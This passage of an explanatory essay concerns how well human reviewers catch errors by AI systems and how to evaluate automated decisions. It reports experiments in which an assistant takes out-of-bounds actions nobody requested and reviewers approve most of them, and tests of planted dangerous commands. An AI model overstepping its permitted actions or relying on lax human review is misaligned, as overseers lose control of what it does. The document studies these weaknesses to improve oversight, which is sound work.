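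Several conditions helped the reviewers. They saw only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so reviewers who read carefully soon found one. In a real queue where one action in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer may work for days without finding any.

Some of the remaining 40% may not have been mistakes. In this group, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, even though nobody had asked for the call. They may have been glad of the help. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, which is a stricter test than whether the user objected.

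Another group had help from a model that handled eight harmless actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the oversteps and approved the rest. An automated check that refers doubtful actions to a person therefore still depends on that person's decisions.

### When people and AI decide together

Most experiments on joint decisions measure only the accuracy of the final answer, which depends on both the catch rate and the false block rate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

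On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Combinations lost accuracy when the task was to choose among fixed options. They did better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image, though not reliably better than the stronger partner.

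Two experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues show how this can happen. In each, the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI was wrong on 27% of the images and the pair on 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That is below the AI's own 73%, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

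In the experiments, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall. The experiments predate much more capable systems. As AI improves, there are probably more tasks where giving a human the final decision lowers accuracy, but we can't tell from these older experiments how many.

Most of the experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was unreliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

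When participants saw both explanations and right answers, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero). When they saw explanations but no right answers, the pair did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). An explanation is more useful to someone who can find out whether it led to a correct answer. No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the papers might account for the gap. The findings of Berger and colleagues are still a reason for the shop to tell the clerk which of the refunds she approved later proved wrong.

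### Errors that no single case reveals

Reviewers have particular trouble with systematic error, because each decision can look reasonable on its own. A University of Washington study of this problem, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), had 528 people screen job applicants. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had equally strong CVs; two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

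People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones, but simulated recommendations that favoured one group shifted their choices towards that group, whichever it was. For well-paid jobs, the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates was 49% without recommendations. It rose to 75% when the AI had a moderate bias towards white candidates, modelled on real systems, and to 90% when it recommended only white candidates. Participants departed measurably from the AI's pattern only when its bias was extreme, and then only slightly.

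Every candidate the AI recommended was qualified, so participants had no strong reason to reject any one recommendation. A recruiter would see the bias only by counting choices across many vacancies. The result is also limited because participants never had to accept a weaker candidate to follow the AI, and they might have resisted if it had passed over a plainly better applicant. They were also online volunteers with no job to fill, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with hiring experience behaved differently.

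Even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand moved choices about 13% away from stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Many employers rely on a recruiter to catch such bias. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. If recruiters behave like the study's participants, they will pass on most of the bias.

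### Fraud findings in Michigan

Sometimes even a weak human check is much better than none. In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that decided who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. According to the news site Bridge Michigan, the system was designed to run without human oversight and flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims. Many had to repay money, and some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. In 2022 the state paid $20 million to settle a class action.

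Metro Times reported that about 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong. Other press reports put the error rate at about 44% for findings that a person had also handled. That figure is less certain because it comes from press reports of the agency's review and counts any human involvement, however slight.

Reviewers may have stopped more errors than these percentages suggest, because the percentages measure how many of the final findings were wrong, not how many wrong findings reviewers caught. If reviewers checked 100 fraud findings, 93 of them wrong, and kept the 7 correct ones, a 44% error rate would mean they also kept about 5.5 wrong ones. They would have stopped the other 87.5, a catch rate of 94%. That calculation assumes that reviewers saw the same kinds of case as the system did alone, which is unlikely. If they mostly handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud, they were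 responsible for less of the drop in the error rate.

The comparison still favours human involvement, since an error rate of 44% is far below 93%. But nearly half of the fraud findings were wrong even with people involved, so a review step would not have made the process safe. Michigan's staff had much more to catch than Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers, because almost all the findings the staff started from were wrong, while the fact-checkers' AI was right about three times in four.

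Correcting the system's errors was slow. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015. That autumn, the agency said employees would start to double-check the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state audit found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them of fraud. Without that explanation, the accused could not easily supply the evidence a reviewer or judge would need.

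### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer use. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues found some evidence of this in medicine. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps, and compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

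Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the system to direct their attention and looked less carefully when it was off.

Critics have offered other explanations for the apparent loss of skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and they compared different patients before and after. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after adopting the system, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A temporary change in attention seems at least as likely as a lasting loss of skill, and the study cannot distinguish between them.

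A shop clerk who has spent a year approving refunds that the system prepared may no longer think to check the date format, as she did when she handled each request herself. The share of the system's errors she catches can fall even while the system's accuracy stays the same. The shop could have her decide some requests without the system each week, which would keep her in practice and show whether her own accuracy was slipping.

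### Designs that raise the catch rate

The simplest change is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language, so a user can compare it with what she wanted. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because they may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach, or approve one that contains a dangerous step. The agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it, so someone or something still has to compare its actions with the plan.

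Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself to stop most oversteps. In a third version of Yan's experiment, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked only about 40% of the oversteps. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the oversteps they saw. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

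A reviewer making a larger decision therefore needs the information that exposes the error. The shop could replace single approvals with a daily list of refunds showing the delivery date, request date and amount side by side. A clerk who sees twelve late requests in a row, all with dates in the same format, is much more likely to notice the fault than one who sees them hours apart. The clerk must get the list before the shop pays the refunds, or the review will only be an audit of money already sent. An employer could likewise give recruiters monthly totals, by group, of the candidates the AI recommended and rejected.

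Another design has the reviewer decide before she sees the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer. Together, these measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who saw no recommendation chose evenly between the groups. A recruiter who records her own choices first would at least notice when the AI's list changes her mind, although the experiment did not test whether she would then resist the list.

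Judging first takes much longer than approving, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. The shop might reserve it for refunds large enough to justify the extra time under the expected-cost rule, plus a small random sample of the rest.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting test cases, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's study. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Each test case has a known answer, so the reviewer can learn straight away whether she was right. Regular test cases also give her a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare.

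The shop would need a fair number of planted errors. If the clerk catches 15 of 100, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. The break-even rate in the earlier example was about 21%, so 100 cases would not quite be enough to tell whether her review paid for itself. Collecting those 100 cases would take ten weeks at two per working day. A team of five clerks, each reviewing two a day, could finish in two weeks, but the result would be the team's overall catch rate, which could hide one clerk who approves everything.

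The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. A clerk may catch every $9,000 refund for a toaster and still miss a misread delivery date, so the shop should draw its test cases from mistakes it has already found. It should also include some unusual but correct requests, because a clerk who learns that odd requests are often tests may start refusing them all.

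## What agreement with past human decisions shows and what it hides

A shop that is considering letting its refund system pay customers without approval can easily test it on the thousands of requests its clerks have already decided. The shop counts how often the system's decision matches the clerk's, and if this agreement rate reaches a threshold, say 95%, it lets the system act. Similarly, the case for an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah rests partly on how often it agrees with doctors.

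The test takes little work because the clerks' decisions are already on file, and the shop gets an answer the same day instead of waiting months to learn which refunds were fraudulent. It also exposes gross faults, such as reading every date backwards, because they make the system disagree with the clerks very often. The agreement rate limits how much less accurate the system can be than the clerks. When two yes-or-no decisions match, both are right or both are wrong, so the system and the clerks can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. A system that agrees with the clerks on 95% of a sample is therefore at most five percentage points less accurate than they are on that sample.

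For some tasks, agreement with past decisions is close to what the user wants. If an assistant sorts a woman's email into messages to read now and messages to read later, her own sorting is probably the best standard, although on reflection she might disagree with some of her choices. A refund decision is different because it can be wrong even if the clerk thought it was right. For example, a clerk might approve a refund for damage that the customer reported after the 30-day limit.

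### An accurate system that fails the test

The five-point limit also applies in the other direction, so a system that agrees with the clerks 95% of the time can be at most five points more accurate than they are. Suppose the clerks are right 90% of the time. One system is right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. Another system imitates the clerks, matches their decisions 97% of the time, and is equally likely to differ from them whether they are right or wrong.

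| Per 1,000 requests | Accurate system | Copying system |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk and system both right | 882 | 873 |
| Only the clerk right | 18 | 27 |
| Only the system right | 98 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 97 |
| Agreement rate | 88.4% | 97.0% |
| System's accuracy | 98.0% | 87.6% |

With a 95% threshold, the shop would reject the system that makes 20 mistakes per thousand requests and promote the one that makes 124.

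This result holds even if the mistakes are not independent. If all 20 of the accurate system's mistakes fell on requests that the clerks also got wrong, its agreement rate would rise only to 92%. A system that made no mistakes would agree with the clerks only on the 90% of requests they got right. Since the clerks were right on only 900 requests, any system that passes the test by matching them on at least 950 must repeat at least 50 of their 100 mistakes.

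If the clerks are very accurate, the same threshold is too lax. With clerks who are right 99.5% of the time, a system could agree with them on 95% of requests and still be wrong on 5.5%, eleven times their error rate. A shop can't tell whether 95% is too strict or too lax without some idea of how often its clerks are right, which the agreement test doesn't measure.

### Rare refusals and Cohen's kappa

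Clerks approve most refund requests. If they refuse 20 in every 1,000, a system that approves everything matches their decisions 98% of the time without checking a single request.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that two deciders would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of approvals and refusals, p_e:

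κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The clerks approve 98% of requests and the system approves 100%, so by chance they would agree on 98% of requests (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0). The observed agreement is also 98%, so kappa is 0.

Suppose a system refuses 25 requests, 15 of which the clerks also refused. It disagrees with them on the five refusals it missed and the ten it added, so the agreement rate is 98.5%, barely different from 98%. But chance agreement is now 95.6%, and kappa is 0.66.

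Kappa still measures agreement with the clerks, even when the clerks are wrong. If approvals and refusals were equally common in the earlier table, the copying system would have a kappa of 0.94 and the accurate one 0.77, so a shop choosing by kappa would still pick the worse system. Kappa also doesn't make up for a shortage of refusals. The system above caught 15 of the clerks' 20 refusals, or 75%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The shop needs more refusals to narrow that range, however many approvals it has.

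### Bias and noise

A system can copy the clerks' mistakes only if those mistakes follow a pattern. If a clerk always misreads one courier's dates, the system can learn to do the same. This kind of mistake is called systematic error, or bias. The system can't learn the random slips she makes when she is tired, called noise, because nothing in the request predicts them.

Suppose that clerks also estimate how much value a damaged item has lost, so that the shop can pay partial refunds. Their estimates are $3 too high on average (the bias) and vary around that average with a standard deviation of $4 (the noise). The mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 3² + 4² = 25. A program that always gives the average clerk's estimate has no noise, so its error is 9, all of it from bias. Averaging the estimates of 16 clerks would do nearly as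 well, with an error of 9 + 16/16 = 10.

The program is a clear improvement on a single clerk, but a test of agreement would overrate it. The mean squared difference between its estimates and a clerk's is 16. For a system that always gave the true value, the figure would be 25, so the test would rank that system below the program. For another clerk it would be 32, because both clerks' estimates scatter. Developers often ask whether a system agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This program passes that test easily, even though it overpays by $3 every time.

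### Models that beat the people they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much a copy gains by removing noise. He used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged 861 psychiatric patients from their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Roughly half the patients had been diagnosed as psychotic and the rest as neurotic, and the psychologists rated each set of scores from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula with fixed weights on the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses.

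For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated. Even when Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the formula predicted better in 72% of the comparisons. But the typical correlation with the diagnosis rose only from 0.28 for a psychologist to 0.31 for the formula.

Goldberg's equations show where the gain came from. The formula's correlation with the diagnosis is 0.31, the product of how well the best possible weights predict the diagnosis (0.46) and how closely the psychologist's own weights resemble those (0.68 on average). A psychologist applies the same weights less consistently, which lowers her correlation by about 0.07. She may also notice combinations of scores that fixed weights can't express, which raised the correlation by about 0.05 here. The formula does slightly better overall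 because consistency adds more than those combinations do.

The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, higher than that of the typical formula. A model of that average did no better, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. A simple formula based on the known relation between scores and diagnoses reached 0.44, so imitation achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too.

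Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges, provided that someone has first coded each piece of information so that a higher value points towards the outcome. Because random weights contain none of a particular judge's skill, some of the success of Goldberg's formulas may come from weighing the right facts the same way every time, rather than from having learned a psychologist's expertise. A later article by Dawes, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, discusses an even simpler method that gives every factor equal weight, and applies it to choosing bullets for the Denver police.

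Imitating past human decisions is therefore reasonable when an organisation can't observe the right answers and its people's decisions are sound on average but inconsistent. Imitation can't correct a mistake that those people share.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's, a London medical school, studied how he and his fellow assessors screened applicants and wrote a program to do the same. The program was meant to save work and make selection more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year, and assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70% of the applicants they interviewed received an offer, so the first screening largely decided who got in.

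In 1979 both the program and the assessors graded that year's applicants. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports a "90-95% correlation" between the program's gradings and the selection panel's. The school had kept modifying the program until it reached that figure. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

IEEE Spectrum reports the same figure as agreement in 90 to 95% of cases, but a correlation measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together. A program that marked every applicant ten points below the panel would correlate perfectly with it without matching a single grade. If grades follow a bell curve and half the applicants pass, a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 means the two graders make the same decision on about 86 to 90% of applicants. The editorial does not give the share of interview decisions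 that matched.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Some staff became concerned that successful applicants lacked diversity, and an internal review found that the program used names and birthplaces. Franglen told the reviewers that these rules came from earlier admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that could act under the Race Relations Act. In a report published in February 1988, the commission found the school guilty of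 racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the record of Parliament, the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system. The panel had been marking down women and applicants with non-European names, so penalizing these applicants helped the program match the panel's decisions. If Franglen had removed the penalties, the program would have treated applicants more fairly but agreed with the panel less.

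Even if the panel had been fair, an overall agreement rate would barely have shown the harm. Sixty applicants are 3% of 2,000, so a program that turned those 60 away and otherwise copied a fair panel exactly would have agreed with it 97% of the time.

The discrimination was also hard to see in the make-up of the student body. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that the school could discriminate at the first stage and still have these students because many entered through clearing, the late round that fills places left over after exam results. Of the non-Caucasian students who got in, 37% came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. The program had marked down many of the non-Caucasian students who came through clearing, but their grades were good enough for a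 place.

Before automation, an applicant might have met a fairer assessor, but the program applied the same penalties to every applicant. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and some treated its results as beyond question. But because the penalties were written in code, the commission had concrete evidence that it would have struggled to get from a panel's private judgments. A language model has no line of code that subtracts 15 points for a name, so an investigator would have to look for the penalty from outside, for instance by changing only the name on an application and comparing the scores.

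### How copying can enlarge a bias

A model can also make a bias larger. Suppose that clerks refuse 60% of borderline claims written in poor English and 40% of equally good claims in fluent English, and that nothing else in the claims predicts their decision. A model built to match the clerks as often as possible will choose their more common decision for each group, so it will refuse every borderline claim in poor English and pay every one in fluent English. The gap in refusal rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100, even though no model using the same information could agree with the clerks more often.

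*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated this with pictures of faces. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It chose "more sad" for 65% of them.

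Like Goldberg's formulas, the network was slightly more accurate than the people it learned from, at 66% against 63%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered it an improvement, but its bias was about five times as large as the people's.

The network could do the task well. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. They then varied the noise in the training answers while keeping a 3% lean towards "more sad". The network's lean stayed at 3% when the answers were otherwise correct. When they were random, the faces didn't help it predict the answer, so it always chose the more common one and called every set of faces more sad, like the refund system that approves everything.

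So modeling people when their judgments are noisy can preserve their bias or make it worse. If a program predicts the average of their ratings, it removes the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. If it instead picks their most likely yes-or-no answer, it can turn a slight lean into a fixed rule, especially on close cases, where people are least consistent.

### Agreement after people have seen the answer

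The agreement rate means even less if the clerks saw the system's recommendation before they decided. In the next part of the face experiment, 50 new participants judged each set, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 33% of the time. If a clerk and a system agreed on 80% of requests when judging separately, and the clerk switched at that rate after seeing the system's answers, the recorded agreement would rise to about 87% without any improvement in the system.

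In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants switched their answers only 11% of the time when they knew the disagreeing answers came from other people. They switched 17% of the time when told that the AI's answers came from a person, and 32% of the time when told that people's answers came from an AI. Participants were responding to the label as well as to the quality of the advice.

Participants' own first answers also changed. They called 49.9% of the sets more sad before they interacted with the AI, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias from earlier sets. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such shift.

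Hiding the recommendation until the clerk has decided therefore solves only part of the problem. A clerk who has worked beside the system for a year may agree with it because she has learned from it. If the shop then trains the next version on her decisions, that version learns from judgments the old one shaped, and each version may agree with her more than the last. The face experiment covered only one round of this cycle, from people to an AI and back to other people, so it doesn't show how far the bias would grow over many rounds.

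The same process can also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about two points on average. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large. Asking clerks whether the system has affected their judgment is therefore a poor way to find out.

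The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these images, participants became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not.

### Language models that copy people and models that depart from them

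In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people chose evenly between racial groups on their own but followed a biased AI's preferences once they saw its list. An employer who compared such a system's choices with those of recruiters working alone would find that they differed, at least for the well-paid jobs where the system favoured white candidates. Much of that difference would disappear if the recruiters had already seen the system's list.

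Some researchers' accuracy figures measure how often a model agrees with past human decisions. In the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, GPT-5-mini's 78% accuracy is the share of its predictions that matched the decisions people had made. If a lender had turned down creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood, a model that approved them would have been scored as wrong. So readers can't tell from the figure whether the model or the humans made the mistakes in the other 22% of cases.

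Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is a more striking example because the researchers knew the right answer. The automated check blocked far more of the commands than the human testers did, and it matched the testers' decisions on only 247 of the 1,053 commands (23%). A system that approved every dangerous command would have scored much higher on agreement, matching the testers on 910 (86%).

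Kappa would hardly have helped, because it is zero for the system that approves everything and about 0.02 for the check, whose blocks had almost no relation to the testers'. In ordinary work, nearly all commands are harmless and both people and the check approve them, so the agreement rate would be far higher. But those easy cases would show little about what either does with a dangerous command.

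The approval records that companies collect from such products have the same weakness. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts. If each approval counted as agreement with the agent's choice, that rate would pass a 95% threshold, however carelessly users had clicked.

### Better uses of agreement

A shop learns more from the comparison if its clerks decide a sample of requests without seeing the system's answers. Decisions made before the shop installed the system also work if the requests have not changed much since. Two clerks should judge at least some of the same requests separately, to show how often people agree with each other. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of requests. No system can then match either clerk on more than 90%, so a 95% threshold makes no sense. If the two clerks agree on 97%, they make few independent mistakes,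 but they may still make many of the same ones.

The shop should also break the results down by group. Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests includes 50 from customers who write in a second language. If the system agrees with the clerks on 80% of those and 96% of the rest, the overall rate is 95.2%, which passes.

But breaking down agreement by group would not have exposed the bias at St George's, because the panel and the program shared it. To find the bias, the school needed to compare how often similar applicants from each group got an interview. The commission recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin. As Lowry and Macpherson point out, the percentage of minority students at a school means little unless the percentage among its applicants is also known. The school could have exposed the 15-point penalty directly by testing the program on pairs of applications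 that differed only in the name, without anyone having to decide which applicants deserved a place.

The size of the disagreements matters as well as their number. Suppose two refund systems each disagree with the clerks on 20 requests in 1,000. If the first system's disagreements all involve refunds of $15, at most $300 is in dispute, compared with up to $60,000 if the second's all involve refunds of $3,000. The shop could report agreement separately for small refunds, large refunds and account closures, since it may grant permission for each separately.

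The most useful step is to find out who was right when the system and the clerks disagreed, because their difference in accuracy depends only on those cases. In the earlier table, the accurate system was right in 98 disagreements and the clerks in 18, so the system was 8 percentage points more accurate. The copying system was right in 3 and the clerks in 27, so it was 2.4 points less accurate. The shop would learn this by investigating 116 requests for the first system and 30 for the second, instead of all 1,000 for each.

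The person who settles these cases should see both answers without knowing which came from the system. She also needs better information than the clerk had, such as the courier's own delivery record. If she has only the clerk's screen and the same training, she may repeat the clerk's mistake and mark the system's correct answer wrong.

She should also check some of the decisions where the system and the clerks agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss the mistakes they share. The copying system and the clerks were both wrong on 97 of the 970 requests where they agreed. A random sample of 50 of those requests would contain about five shared mistakes, enough to show that the shop's clerks are a poor standard. For refunds, the courier's record can settle most of these cases, but a medical school has no such record for the applicants it turned away, because it never sees how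 they would have done as students.

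## Judging decisions by outcomes instead of agreement

The courier's delivery record is a reference standard, meaning a measure of the right answer that does not come from the people the system would replace. For loans, the lender can use repayment. The standard has to cover the cases where the system and people disagree, which is harder for loans than for refunds. The courier's record exists whether or not the shop paid the refund, but the lender has no repayment record for applicants it turned down.

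### The applicants people refused

Suppose a lender tests a system on old loan applications, and the system would approve 600 of the applicants. Loan officers had approved 500 of those applicants, and 25 of the 500 defaulted. The officers had refused the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

If all 100 applicants the officers had refused would have repaid, the system's failure rate is 25 in 600, or 4.2%. If all 100 would have defaulted, it is 125 in 600, or 20.8%. The failure rate among the other 500 was 5%, so the system might be choosing slightly better than the officers or about four times worse. Collecting more applications of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width, 16.7 percentage points, is the share of the system's approvals that the officers had refused.

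Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because past decisions determined which cases have a known outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could easily check the cases where the system was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made the loan and the company knew whether the borrower repaid. But he could not check the cases where the system was more lenient, which mattered for extending credit to more people.

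The lender can't safely assume that the 100 would have defaulted at the same 5% rate as everyone else, because the officers may have had good reasons for refusing some of them that they didn't record in the file. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair a credit model was for all applicants.

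Letting the system run and learn from its own results can make this worse. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. Retraining on those cases pushes the model to the most extreme setting it can take, because none of them counts against it.

### Ways to narrow the range

If some officers are more lenient than others, the lender can use the difference to test the system. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applications, and the lenient one approves 900 while the strict one approves 800. The lender takes the lenient officer's 900 approvals and removes the 100 the system rates riskiest, as if the system had refused them. The lender knows how many of the remaining 800 defaulted and can compare that with the strict officer's 800. If 40 of the system's group defaulted and 56 of the strict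 officer's did, the system was better at picking whom to refuse.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls this method contraction. It doesn't require guessing what a refused applicant would have done. But the two officers must receive similar applications, and the method can't test a system more lenient than the most lenient officer. The lenient officer has also already refused 100 applicants, so if she is unusually good at spotting risky ones, her skill will make the system look better than it is.

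A randomised trial can show more. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes randomly choosing the cases in which people see the AI's advice. A person still makes every decision, so a court or hospital can run the trial even where the law forbids the AI from deciding.

Suppose the lender assigns 1,000 applicants to officers working alone and 1,000 to officers who see the system's advice. In each group, the system alone would approve 600. For simplicity, assume officers approve only people from those 600.

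| | Officers alone | Officers with advice | Both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 510 | |
| Defaulted | 25 | 60 | At least 60 of the 600 |
| Repaid | 475 | 450 | At least 475 of the 600 |
| Possible failure rate of the system alone | 4.2% to 20.8% | 10% to 25% | 10% to 20.8% |

Because the lender assigned applicants at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would default. The officers with advice therefore approved 35 more applicants who defaulted and refused 25 more who would have repaid. The lender can conclude that the advice did harm without knowing what would have happened to any particular refused applicant.

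Combining the two groups gives a less exact measure of the system working alone. The first group shows that at least 475 of the 600 would repay, and the second shows that at least 60 would default. The system's failure rate is therefore at least 10%, twice the rate among the unaided officers' approvals. D'Amour explains that combining the groups gives a tighter range than comparing the system with each one separately. The method assumes that whether a borrower repays depends on getting the loan, and not on whether the officer saw any advice or on who else got a loan.

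The most direct way to estimate how many refused applicants would have defaulted is to approve some of them at random. If the lender approves 20 of the 100 and 4 default, perhaps 8 to 40 of the 100 would have defaulted. At the cost of four bad loans, the lender can put the system's failure rate between about 5.5% and 11%, a much narrower range than before.

Approving loans at random can also harm borrowers, who may be left with debts and a worse credit record if they default. If a court released defendants at random, one of them could harm someone who never agreed to an experiment. The lender can reduce the harm by capping the loans or choosing only applicants the officers found borderline, but then it learns only about small loans or borderline applicants. It never needs to refuse anyone at random, because it learns nothing about repayment from a refusal.

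Without an experiment, the lender can fill in the missing outcomes from those of similar people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if the recorded facts account for who was refused and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If officers used unrecorded information, it gives only a range. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling some gaps from cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts agree because the answer is clear, but it would carry over any mistake they share.

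### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known attempt to solve the problem concerns bail. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, so researchers could compare judges with an algorithm on a single, measurable goal.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Of 758,027 defendants, judges released 73.6%, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record but not their race, and tested it on cases not used in training. Their 2017 working paper describes the method in detail.

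The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the defendants it ranked in the riskiest 1% would miss court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. The judges may have known the risk and still thought jail too harsh, so this alone does not prove that they misjudged it.

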